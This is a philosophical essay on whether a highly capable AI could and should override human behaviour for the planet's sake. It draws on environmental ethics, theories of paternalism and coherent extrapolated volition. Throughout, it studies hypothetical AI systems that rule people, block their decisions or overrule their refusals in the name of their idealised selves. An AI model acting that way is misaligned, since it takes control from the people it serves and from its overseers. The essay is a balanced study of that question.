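# Could a Highly Capable AI Reform Human Behaviour for the Good of the Planet, and Would It Be Right?

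## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Benevolent correction means changing what people do, from outside and for a good end, whether or not they asked for it. Parents do it to children, and governments do it to adults with speed limits and fishing quotas. Some people think that a highly capable AI could do it to all of humanity, and should, because humanity is damaging the planet. Whether such a scheme would work is a separate question from whether it would be right.

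In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2023) wrote that some might propose that AI itself govern humanity, because human intelligence does not seem equal to the problem of climate change. He does not support the idea. The strongest version of the argument is that human behaviour is doing serious damage to the Earth, and that people have not changed enough, although they have known about the damage for decades and have had science, treaties and elections with which to change course. On this view, a wiser agent that understood both the Earth and human beings better than any government does, and had no election to win and no financial stake in oil, could do what people have failed to do. Defenders of this view need only suppose that the AI would do better than people have done so far, not that it would be perfect.

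### The state of the planet

That record is poor on most standard measures. Earth scientists track nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure in areas such as climate, fresh water and land use. They expect the planet to stay roughly as stable as it was while farming and cities developed if humanity keeps within these limits. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reported that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disruption of nutrient cycles, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk, and all seven are getting worse.

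The most detailed figures are for climate. People emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the yearly emissions report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP now considers a breach of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit unavoidable. Even its lowest scenario has warming peaking at about 1.7–1.8°C mid-century, and requires emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. The 2035 reduction would be between a quarter and a third of the required cut. UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

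Still, "people have failed to change" is too strong. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil carbon dioxide this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. This is weak evidence of reform, because part of the fall comes from the oil shock that followed the conflict in Iran, and rising emissions from land use push the total up from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate the world will use up the remaining 150 billion tonnes of its 1.5°C budget in less than four years. But the total has grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. There has also been at least one clear success. As Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) points out, the ozone layer is healing because countries agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it, although Sangomla adds that the recovery has slowed.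 The evidence supports the claim that people are changing much too slowly, but does not establish that they are unable to change.

### Four causes of damaging behaviour

At least four things can make people slow to stop damaging the planet, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Suppose a family lives in an old, draughty house. The parents are careful to switch off lights, but they don't know that heating uses most of their energy. Their problem is ignorance, which information can correct. Once they learn this, they decide to insulate the loft, which would pay for itself in a few years, but they put off ringing the installer for three winters. Their problem is now weakness of will, because they are acting against their own settled judgement. More information will not help, but a reminder might, or an appointment that goes ahead unless they cancel it.

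The family also burns wood, as does everyone else on the street, though they lack neither the knowledge nor the resolve to stop. Suppose a stove saves its owner $300 a year in heating bills, and its smoke does $30 of harm to each of the twenty households, including the owner's. If all twenty burn wood, each family saves $300 but suffers $600 of harm, leaving it $300 worse off than if nobody had a stove. Yet a family that gives up its stove alone loses the $300 and avoids only $30 of harm, so it does $270 better by burning, whatever the neighbours do. This is a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. The street needs an arrangement that binds all twenty families at once, and all twenty would have reason to vote for it.

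The family also flies to a beach every year. It knows what flying does to the climate, and it doesn't fly from weakness of will. Suppose it also lives somewhere mild and is rich enough to adapt, so that it would lose more than it gained even if everyone stopped flying. The people who would benefit live on low islands or have not been born, and their interests conflict with the family's. Unless somebody compensates the family, no agreement leaves everyone better off, and someone has to decide whose interests to put first.

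The same causes can operate in a country. The Global Carbon Project projects that India's fossil emissions will grow 4.4% in 2026, faster than their ten-year average of 3.5%. What follows is supposition about why, to show how much turns on the answer:

- Planners may have overestimated the price of solar power and ordered coal plants by mistake. Better forecasts would put that right.
- Ministers may have set a date for closing old plants, and may postpone it before each election. They need something that holds them to their own plan, such as a law that is hard to amend.
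- India would bear the whole cost of a faster cut and receive only part of the benefit, and China alone produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions. A treaty that binds the other large emitters would change the sum. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was an agreement among countries of this general kind.
- Cheap power now may be worth more to poor Indians than a cooler planet in 2080. Coeckelbergh notes that people who lack clean water or suffer from malaria might not put climate change first. Richer countries could pay them to choose differently. Otherwise somebody would have to overrule them.

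Real cases mix these causes, and people disagree about how much each one matters. Coeckelbergh thinks that talk of shared responsibility hides how much more some people contribute to climate change, and profit from it, than others. If he is right, much of what looks like general human folly is a conflict between those who benefit and those who suffer.

The cause of the behaviour matters for any claim about a *wiser* agent. Ignorance and weakness of will are failures of judgement or self-control, so wisdom is at least the right kind of remedy. But the wood-burning families are making no mistake, given what their neighbours do, and the family on the beach need not be making one either. An AI could change their behaviour by helping them make binding agreements with one another or by taking a side, but both require something besides superior insight.

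### Four means of steering

An AI that set out to correct people would have four kinds of means available, which run from mild to strong:

- Persuading. The AI offers facts, reasons or appeals, and people can weigh them and say no. It might tell the family where its heat goes.
- Arranging choices. The AI changes the way options appear, for example by listing the vegetable dishes first or by making the green electricity tariff the default. Such a change is a nudge if it shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or much altering the incentives.
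- Making and enforcing rules. The AI sets limits, taxes or bans and penalises people who break them. At the far end stands what Coeckelbergh calls the Green Leviathan, an all-powerful authority, possibly an AI, that rules people in order to protect the environment.
- Acting on the mind. The AI changes or blocks a decision directly. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer of this sort, the God Machine, which stops people from deciding to commit gravely immoral acts.

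A person can ignore an argument, and can decline a default if she notices it. Enforced rules and action on the mind allow override, which is correction that takes effect even when the person knowingly refuses it. Most of the moral difficulty comes from override, though arguments and defaults raise some too, as the next few definitions show.

### Freedom, autonomy and paternalism

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes two meanings of freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others. A city that bars petrol cars from its centre reduces the negative freedom of drivers. Positive freedom is mastery over one's own decisions. A man who wants to stop gambling and cannot lacks it, even if nobody is forcing him to bet. An editor of Berlin's lecture compared negative freedom to having doors open and positive freedom to being able to walk through them. The Stanford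 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* begins with a driver who has negative freedom because nobody forces them to take a particular route. The driver lacks positive freedom if the route is determined by a compulsion they would gladly be rid of.

Autonomy, which is close to positive freedom, means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. Someone who gives up beef after thinking about methane emissions acts autonomously. It is less clear that a person does so if they eat less beef because an app has quietly moved it to the bottom of every menu.

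These distinctions complicate the ranking of means from mild to strong. Coeckelbergh argues that nudging preserves negative freedom, since it coerces nobody, but damages positive freedom, since it bypasses a person's reasoning. On that view, an open ban, which people can read and campaign against, may respect their reasoning more than a hidden nudge does. The ranking therefore holds for how hard a means is to refuse, but is much less secure for how disrespectful it is. Berlin pointed out that rulers have historically used the concept of positive freedom to control and repress people, so appealing to it does not automatically favour the person being influenced.

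Paternalism is interfering with a person against their will on the ground that it is better for that person. The usual example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy; it is done without their consent; and it is done only in the belief that it will improve their welfare or promote their interests, values or good. "Without their consent" is a little wider than "against their will", because a person who never learns of the interference has neither agreed nor refused. This difference matters much more for software that people do not notice than for helmet laws.

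Soft paternalists would interfere only where a choice is uninformed or not truly voluntary. Arneson's test in *Paternalism* (1998) is whether the person chose "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere with informed, voluntary choices too. John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge shows the difference. A man who speaks no English is about to step onto it, and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it is clear that he knows about the damage, and then let him cross if he still wants to, whereas a hard paternalist might still stop him.

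The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, a distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. A weak paternalist corrects only people's means, where those means would defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist will also overrule the ends. If the family wants lower bills and is wasting money on heat, steering it towards insulation corrects its means. If it understands the costs and simply likes a warm house with the windows open, steering it away from that corrects an end.

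Paternalism would cover only some of what an environmental AI might do. Under Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), power may be used over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A government may therefore stop a factory owner from poisoning a town's drinking water, but not from drinking the poisoned water himself. So it matters a great deal whose good the AI is acting for. It might make a family insulate its loft because the family will be better off, which is paternalism. It might shut down the family's stove to prevent harm to the child next door, who has asthma. Or it might forbid the family to drain a pond full of rare newts for the good of nature, even if no human would miss them. The harm principle supports that ban only if newts or ponds count among the "others".

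Writers do not always distinguish these. In Coeckelbergh's imagined Green Leviathan, the AI decides "paternalistically" that its rule over humans is better for the planet. By the encyclopedia's definition, ruling people for the planet's sake is paternalistic only if the ruler does it because those people will benefit. Coeckelbergh also describes the regime as being for the good of humankind, which does fit the definition but needs a different defence from ruling for the planet's sake.

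### The premises

The case for letting an AI correct human behaviour for the good of the planet rests on six premises:

- **P1, a good to aim at:** "the good of the planet" picks out something definite enough to pursue.
- **P2, knowledge:** the AI knows what that good is, and which changes in behaviour would serve it.
- **P3, power:** the AI can bring those changes about, on a scale that makes a difference.
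- **P4, permissible means:** the way it does so does not wrong the people it corrects, or the end is important enough to justify the wrong.
- **P5, authority:** the AI has a right to do the correcting, which takes more than being correct.
- **P6, trust:** people have good grounds to rely on the AI to be right and well-meaning, and to remain so once it holds power.

Permissible means and authority are the two terms most easily confused. A stranger directing traffic outside a school may be doing exactly what a police officer would do, but drivers may still ask what authority he has to do it.

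The full claim, that an AI may override people for the planet's sake, needs all six, so an opponent has to refute only one. Weaker versions require less. An AI that only gives advice needs knowledge to advise well, but hardly any authority, because people can ignore it. An AI that enforces carbon limits on people who refuse them needs full authority. One that blocks decisions inside people's heads would also need an extraordinary degree of trust, because the people it corrected might be unable to notice its mistakes.

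## What "the good of the planet" means and whether an AI could know it

The Earth, as a ball of rock, will outlast anything people do to it, so "the good of the planet" must mean the good of something on it. The planetary boundaries framework uses the conditions in which farming and cities developed as its baseline. That is a sensible choice for people, but not the only possible one. Philosophers have mostly defended three accounts of whose good matters.

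On the human-centred account, the good of the planet is the good of present and future people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* notes that, on this view, even cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its consequences for people. The account still supports most of the usual case for cutting greenhouse emissions, because future people will need a climate they can farm in.

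The sentience account adds every being that can feel. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott does not hold this view, but he sets out the case for it fairly in *Animal Liberation* (1980). On this argument, pain is bad whoever suffers it, and the ability to speak or do sums has no obvious bearing on how bad it is. If someone replies that only rational beings count, the defender of animals points out that infants cannot reason either, yet nobody would use them in painful experiments.

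The ecosystem account comes from Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist who sketched a "land ethic" in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold judged an act right or wrong by whether it tends to protect or damage the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the whole community of living things. On this view, a species or a forest can matter for its own sake, even if nothing in it has feelings. Callicott's *The land ethic* traces the idea to Darwin, who thought that ethics began as the rules that hold a group together and widened as families merged into tribes and tribes into nations. Leopold extended the group to soils, waters, plants and animals, with humans as ordinary members. Since ecologists no longer picture nature as a steady balance, Callicott suggests judging a disturbance by its scale. Species died out and climates shifted long before there were people, but he thinks the present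 changes are wrong because of their speed and reach.

### The charge of "environmental fascism"

If people are ordinary members of the community, Leopold's maxim ought to apply to them too. When deer overrun a forest, wildlife managers shoot some to reduce their numbers, and humans do far more damage than deer. The philosopher William Aiken concluded that, under the land ethic, our species would have a duty to eliminate 90% of its own members. In 1983, the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called the view "environmental fascism" because it seemed to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole.

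Callicott agrees that an ethic with this implication would be monstrous. But he denies that the land ethic implies this, because Leopold meant his ethic to add to human ethics, not replace it. A woman who becomes a citizen and owes taxes still owes care to her parents. In the same way, someone who accepts duties to the living community still has to respect human rights.

Duties can clash, so Callicott adds two rules of priority. The first is that duties to older and closer communities come first, which puts family before country and people before forests. The second is that a stronger interest can reverse that order. Parents may favour their own children, for example, but they should not buy them luxuries while children down the road go without food.

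Callicott tests the rules on a case that a critic, Gary Varner, put to him. Voters must decide whether to save the spotted owl by restricting logging in the American Northwest, and 10,000 loggers stand to lose their jobs. Under the rule about closeness, the loggers' interests come first. Callicott answers that the owl faces extinction, whereas the loggers would lose income, which money can make good, and a way of life, which they can replace. If the choice were between felling millions of ancient trees and killing thousands of loggers, he would save the loggers.

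That rules out the mass killing, but it is less reassuring about anything short of it. Those cases depend almost entirely on the rule about stronger interests, and to apply it somebody has to judge how the interest of an owl species compares with that of a logging town. Callicott finds the answer "crystal clear", but a logger might not. An AI that applied his rules around the world would need such a comparison for every species and every town, and the rules do not provide one.

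### A cull on an island

Brennan and Lo (2002), in *Environmental Ethics*, open their survey of the field by asking whether it is permissible, or even required, to cull feral animals for the sake of an ecosystem. Here is an invented case. An island has 2,000 feral goats and the last 300 plants of a shrub that grows nowhere else. Fifty families earn $400,000 a year between them from goat meat and visiting hunters. An AI with perfect information makes the following forecast:

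- If nobody intervenes, the goats will eat the last shrub within eight years.
- Marksmen could kill every goat in two years.
- Contraceptive darts would also rid the island of goats, without killing any, but would take twelve years, which is too late for the shrub.
- The shrub contains no useful drug, and apart from a handful of botanists nobody will ever miss it.

Someone with the human-centred account will leave the goats alone. The families would lose their living and hardly anyone would gain. (If millions of people cared about the shrub the sum might come out differently, but the AI has checked, and they don't.)

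On the sentience account, the death of 2,000 goats matters a great deal, while the shrub has no moral weight because it feels nothing. People who hold this account may still disagree. If a fifth of the goats starve in a hard winter, someone who wants to minimise suffering might choose the darts so that fewer goats are born to starve. Someone who thinks animals have rights will reject the marksmen and also object to the families. *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan, 1985) lists an end to all commercial and sport hunting among the movement's goals.

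A follower of Leopold will have the animals shot. Callicott observes that killing feral animals is often the most direct way to save an endangered plant. He also does not think it wrong in itself to kill a fellow member of the living community, whose members survive by eating one another. The rule about stronger interests then puts the shrub's survival above the families' income.

They all have the same forecast, accurate down to the exact number of goats. Better data would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the data should be used to achieve. An AI has to take a side whether it acts on the island or decides to do nothing.

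Not every case is like this. By 1998, in *‘Back Together Again’ Again*, Callicott was describing animal liberation and environmental ethics as natural allies, while Sagoff had subtitled *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* "Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce". Which view looks right depends on the case. Slower warming is probably good for future people, for most animals and for nearly every ecosystem, and an AI could pursue it without settling whose good comes first. Much of what people mean by the good of the planet is good for people, animals and ecosystems alike, and in those cases the premise that the phrase names something definite (P1) looks fairly safe.

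*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that people with different values agree about goods such as health and wealth because these serve almost any purpose. But the agreement ends once people have plenty of those goods and the power to pursue their particular purposes. An AI that could remake whole landscapes would soon face disagreements like the one over the goat islands.

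### If there are moral truths to find

Perhaps a wise enough AI could work out which account is correct. Having it copy the values people already have would be dangerous, as the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold explain in *Living with artificial intelligence: how do we get it right?* People do terrible things to one another and to other sentient creatures, and easily ignore the suffering of strangers. A much more powerful mind with the same failings would do the same things on a larger scale, so for safety's sake machines must behave better than we do. Price and Vold think that such machines would be clever enough to work out how, if there is a way. But somebody has to tell them what they are looking for, precisely enough that they will find it, and people are confused and divided about that. Price and Vold call this the "getting started" problem.

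How hard it is to know what is good for the planet depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, at least some of the people arguing about the goats are mistaken, just as they would be if they had miscounted the goats. An AI might discover the mistake roughly as a good philosopher would, by correcting factual errors, looking for principles that explain the judgements people are surest of, and testing those principles against counterexamples. Infants, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that only rational beings count. An AI could also do this on an enormous scale. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought, and expects AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human.

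Intelligence alone may still not be enough. A chess program can teach itself because checkmate is easy to recognise, but nothing on the island shows the AI when it has reached the correct view about shrubs. It has to test moral theories against moral judgements, and its first judgements come from people. Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. Humanity has hardly begun to reflect, so today's moral agreement is weak evidence of where long reflection would lead.

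If people's moral views never converged, that might itself count against moral realism. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out an argument that many philosophers have made, that if people who were rational, open to evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts would still disagree about morality, then there are no objective moral facts. The inference is open to doubt, because there might be moral truths that no amount of reflection can reach. But an AI could not reach those truths by reflection either.

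A realist can point to moral progress, such as the end of legal slavery, as a sign that human minds discover moral truths and that better minds would discover more. Forethought is unconvinced. We judge the past by values we inherited from it, so history naturally seems to have been moving towards them. Some changes also owed a good deal to pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of hostility from the US government. And a lot of progress happened because people who were wronged organised. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, can't organise, and neither can shrubs or people who will be born in 2150. An AI that learned its ethics from the record of human progress would therefore find least guidance on the questions that matter most here.

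Even if an AI knew what was right, it could pursue something else, since a system can be intelligent without having good goals.

### If there are none

Suppose instead that no moral claim is true independently of what anyone thinks. "Better" could still mean something.

It could mean more consistent. A woman who campaigns against whaling but eats factory-farmed pork may realise she cannot defend both once someone points out the conflict. An AI could find thousands of such conflicts. But consistency rules out very little, since every position on the goats can be consistent, and so can a plan to pave over the island.

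"The good of the planet" could mean a fair compromise. The islanders might fence off the valley where the shrubs grow, shoot the goats inside it and leave the rest to the families. Many people could accept that. But goats and unborn people cannot bargain, and anyone who bargains for them has to decide how large their share should be, which is what the original dispute was about.

"Better" could also mean closer to what people would want if they were better informed. Friends treat each other this way. If you ask for orange juice, a friend who knows there is only lemonade will probably bring you that. The most developed attempt to turn this idea into a goal for an AI is more than twenty years old.

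### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humankind. He explains the term with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision, which was to ask for box A.

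The input is knowledge of people's minds, either a complete readout of each brain or an approximate model. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website about AI alignment, specifies that these people are all living humans, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI.

The AI then predicts what these people would want under four idealising changes:

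- They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, or longer. Someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana would, after another week's thought, see a simple one and prefer it.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Killing Steve is therefore not part of his volition.
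- They have "grown up farther together". The AI models people living and arguing with one another, not deciding alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky names three ways these predictions can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, when Fred's wish might turn out any of several ways. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the actual Fred. At short distance he would readily agree with it, at medium distance he would need a long education first, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

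Last, the AI combines the wishes and acts only where they cohere. It considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity can outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60%. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a machine that turns the world into paperclips, because nearly everybody would want not to be killed by it, but should leave pizza toppings alone, because people will never agree about them. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should shut down safely.

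Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to block something than to steer people towards it. For example, if our remote idealised selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the same essay he doubted whether to build such weightings into the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to replace with something better. The procedure is meant to determine what system people would want, and they might want no such AI at all.

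Its cautious preference for blocking over steering would not help much on the island, because "don't shoot the goats" and "don't let the shrub die out" are both prohibitions. Many environmental choices are like this. Doing nothing also destroys something, so the preference cannot settle which destruction to block.

The goats, the shrub and people not yet born also have no wishes in the calculation, and count only as far as idealised living humans would care about them. Arbital defends leaving other mammals out on the grounds that if we ought to care about them, and would after enough thought, our idealised wishes will already include that concern. It adds that nobody knows what an idealised goat would want, and that we might regret giving it a vote. Arbital also predicts that even a small minority with strong feelings could protect animals from cruelty, since few people would gain much from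 the cruelty. A commenter on the page replies that one could just as well give weight to future generations, or to every creature whose wishes an AI can extrapolate, and that no choice is obvious. The procedure therefore cannot settle which of the three accounts of the planet's good is right, because it starts from the wishes of people now alive and moves to a wider account only if they would choose to.

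Arbital raises the concern that 90% of humanity might, even after idealisation, be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves. It suggests a veto based on the idealised wishes of those who contributed to the project. This might prevent a horrific outcome, but it gives special power to whoever builds the AI, and Yudkowsky had insisted that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

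The objection that matters most for benevolent correction is that idealised wishes may be alien to the people they are attributed to. Suppose the AI reports that the islanders, fully idealised, would want everyone to leave the island for ever, for reasons that no islander can follow. The islanders may be in Fred's position, asking for the wrong box. Or the idealising may have turned them into different creatures, whose wishes are no longer the islanders' own. We can find out whether Fred is wrong by opening the box, but if there are no moral facts apart from idealised wishes, we have no comparable way to tell which of these is true of the islanders.

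Philosophers had raised versions of this worry about "ideal advisers" long before. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 (2013) applied four objections by the philosopher David Sobel to Yudkowsky's scheme:

- A person's idealised self would give different advice at different times, and it is unclear which advice should win.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one spoils your judgement of the next. An ideal adviser might have to live them in turn, with amnesia in between, and could misjudge them all when the memories came back.
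- The whole process might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might dread living on after severe brain damage.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade, like a parliament. They think this avoids the first three objections but leaves the one about death mostly intact. They also point out that the scheme only has to give an AI a good enough idea of what is valuable, not define it, so the scheme can work despite some errors.

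That defence is reasonable for an AI that advises, but much weaker for one that overrides people, who would have to live with the errors. Yudkowsky thought that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allowed that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But Berlin's warning about rulers who invoke positive freedom seems to fit an AI that overrules people in the name of their idealised selves at least as well as it fits a politician.

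### Acting on an AI's moral word

Now suppose the AI only gives advice. It has been right about everything anyone could check, and it tells the islanders they ought to shoot the goats. They have listened to its reasons and don't find them convincing. Would it be right for them to shoot the goats anyway, just because the AI says they should?

Few people would object to taking an AI's word for how fast goats eat shrubs. Taking its word that the shrubs matter more than the goats feels different, and philosophers disagree about why. In a 2009 paper on moral testimony, Alison Hills describes a woman who begins to wonder whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend, and believes the friend's answer that it is. Hills grants that the woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she does not understand why. She cannot explain it or work out what follows for the next case, and when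 she refuses a steak she is not responding to the reasons that make refusing right. Sarah McGrath saw a puzzle here for moral realists, because if moral facts are like other facts, accepting them from an expert should seem no stranger than accepting chemistry from a chemist. Part of the explanation may be that we can check a chemist's record but have no independent way to check who is good at morality.

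Critics think the strangeness of moral deference is overstated. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask for moral advice, often because they are too close to a problem to judge it well. David Enoch argues that when your action might wrong somebody, and an adviser is more likely than you to be right, refusing to defer puts others at risk for the sake of your own moral independence. His argument is strong in environmental cases, where the people who make a mistake are seldom the ones harmed by it. Yet it applies only if the islanders have reason to think the AI is the better moral judge, and its record on goats and rainfall does not show that it is.

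Popular approval doesn't show it either. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. In the same year, Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human adviser. People seem to like what an AI writes but still distrust it as an adviser. Neither study could test whether the advice was right, and a model could earn high ratings merely by sounding wise.

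If an AI can explain a conclusion well enough for the islanders to see the reasons for it, they don't need to defer to the AI. They need to defer only when no explanation can make the reasons clear to them, and those are the conclusions they are least able to check. In a handoff, where people transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, everyone would be expected to accept such conclusions routinely.

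Even if the AI is right, this troubles Price and Vold, who call it the "destination" problem. An AI might allocate a hospital's resources more fairly than people can, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. On a larger scale, we might live in "a well-curated moral zoo", behind fences so well placed that we never noticed them. Price and Vold accept that losing a freedom can be progress, as with the freedoms to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants. The islanders' hunting differs from these because it harms only goats, not other people.

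## Interfering for people's own good and interfering to prevent harm to others

A ban on slavery takes away a freedom that people used to harm others, while a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets takes away one that they used mostly at their own risk. Many complaints about an AI that corrects people rest on the assumption that its interference would be paternalistic, like the helmet law. The strength of these complaints depends on what is wrong with paternalism and on how much of an environmental AI's work would be paternalistic.

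### What makes paternalism wrong

Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good partly because he thought that "the most ordinary man or woman" knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anybody else can. Outsiders have to rely on general rules, and even a sound rule may not fit a particular person. Mill thought the strongest argument was that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. A majority deciding what people owe to others is at least judging its own interests, but when it decides how a neighbour should live, it is judging what is good for somebody else, or merely what it finds distasteful.

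All this depends on what outsiders know, and an AI could know far more about a person than the neighbours Mill had in mind. With ten years of a man's messages, bank statements and sleep records, it might predict better than he could whether he would be happier without a car.

Mill's argument from individuality would still hold. He held that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, and that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger with use. A man whose AI always chose correctly for him would get good results but very little practice in using his own judgement. Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see how they turned out. But this argument protects some choices much better than others, because people may express their individuality by becoming nuns or mountaineers but seldom do so by choosing a boiler.

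Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. Jessica Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Jonathan Quong's account, on which A acts paternalistically when A tries to improve B's life because A has a low opinion of B's ability to manage it, even with the relevant information. A treats an adult as unable, at least for now, to pursue her own good. This need not involve force. Quong's example is refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that she will spend it on heroin.

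How insulting it is to be overruled for one's own good depends partly on who does it. A citizen who overrules another treats an equal as an inferior, but an AI that outperformed everybody would not rank any person below another. Few people feel humiliated when a calculator corrects their arithmetic. Begon also reports a more general reply, that everyone reasons badly some of the time, so distrusting someone's judgement need not be an insult. The people who switch the AI on may still insult everyone else, especially if they exempt themselves from its interference.

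Seana Shiffrin and Michael Cholbi object that the paternalist puts her own will in place of another person's, even if her low opinion of that person is accurate. Someone who hides a smoker's cigarettes does this even if the smoker agrees that she ought to give up. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, distinguishes three powers that a paternalist can interfere with: recognising which options deserve thought, choosing among them, and carrying out the choice. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina wants to stop Ursula from enrolling at a college called Middling. She could make it harder for Ursula to enrol, make Middling look less attractive, or keep Ursula from ever taking it seriously. Ursula has most reason to resent the last and least reason to resent the first, because the power to recognise which options deserve thought is closest to who she is.

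By that ranking, an AI that cancelled a woman's flight to Thailand would wrong her less than one that kept her from ever thinking of Thailand, although she would complain only about the cancellation. Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong and make such acts permissible. An act is not paternalistic if the person agrees to it or if it consists only of giving her reasons.

Jonathan Parry's account of why paternalism is wrong is probably the hardest for a superior AI to answer. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they do with their bodies or property. To "use" someone's good is to treat a benefit to her as one's justification. As Parry put it in a 2024 talk, when we reject a helpful intervention, others may not justify it by pointing to the benefits we turned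 down. A neighbour who repaints your fence without asking wrongs you even if he paints beautifully and thinks highly of you, because the fence is yours. An AI could likewise be right about what is good for a person, and perfectly respectful, and still violate her right by using that good to justify interfering.

A critic can deny that a person owns her own good in this way. Her pain gives other people a reason to help her, and she may not be able to cancel that reason by telling them to disregard it. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, disputes Daniel Groll's related view that hard paternalism always violates a competent adult's rights.

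### Feinberg's threshold and Conly's bans

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that others may interfere with a person's choice only if it is not voluntary enough. For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary if the person is not coerced, knows the facts, is in a settled state of mind, reasons soundly and thinks carefully beforehand. Hardly any choice fully meets all these conditions, so he treated voluntariness as a matter of degree.

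Interfering only when a person's decision falls below some threshold of competence may be workable while nobody can measure competence. An AI that watched people closely might find a lapse of attention or a bad inference behind half of what they did, and each would be an excuse to step in. Begon also worries that whoever sets the threshold may set it higher for groups they already distrust, and that some people value being impulsive and would not want anyone to protect them from it.

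Richard Arneson objects that too much depends on the threshold. A soft paternalist may block a ruinous choice that falls just short of it, but must allow an equally ruinous choice that just meets it. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005), he calls Feinberg's arguments the best available against hard paternalism, and concludes from their failure that no successful case against it exists.

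In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) sets no threshold for interfering. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't listen, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary situations are like this one, because people reason badly in ways that education does not cure; otherwise, nobody would still take up smoking. So she would ban cigarettes and trans fats, raise compulsory saving and limit personal debt. She prefers bans to nudges and incentives, and her only condition is that a measure does more good than harm, including psychological and social harm.

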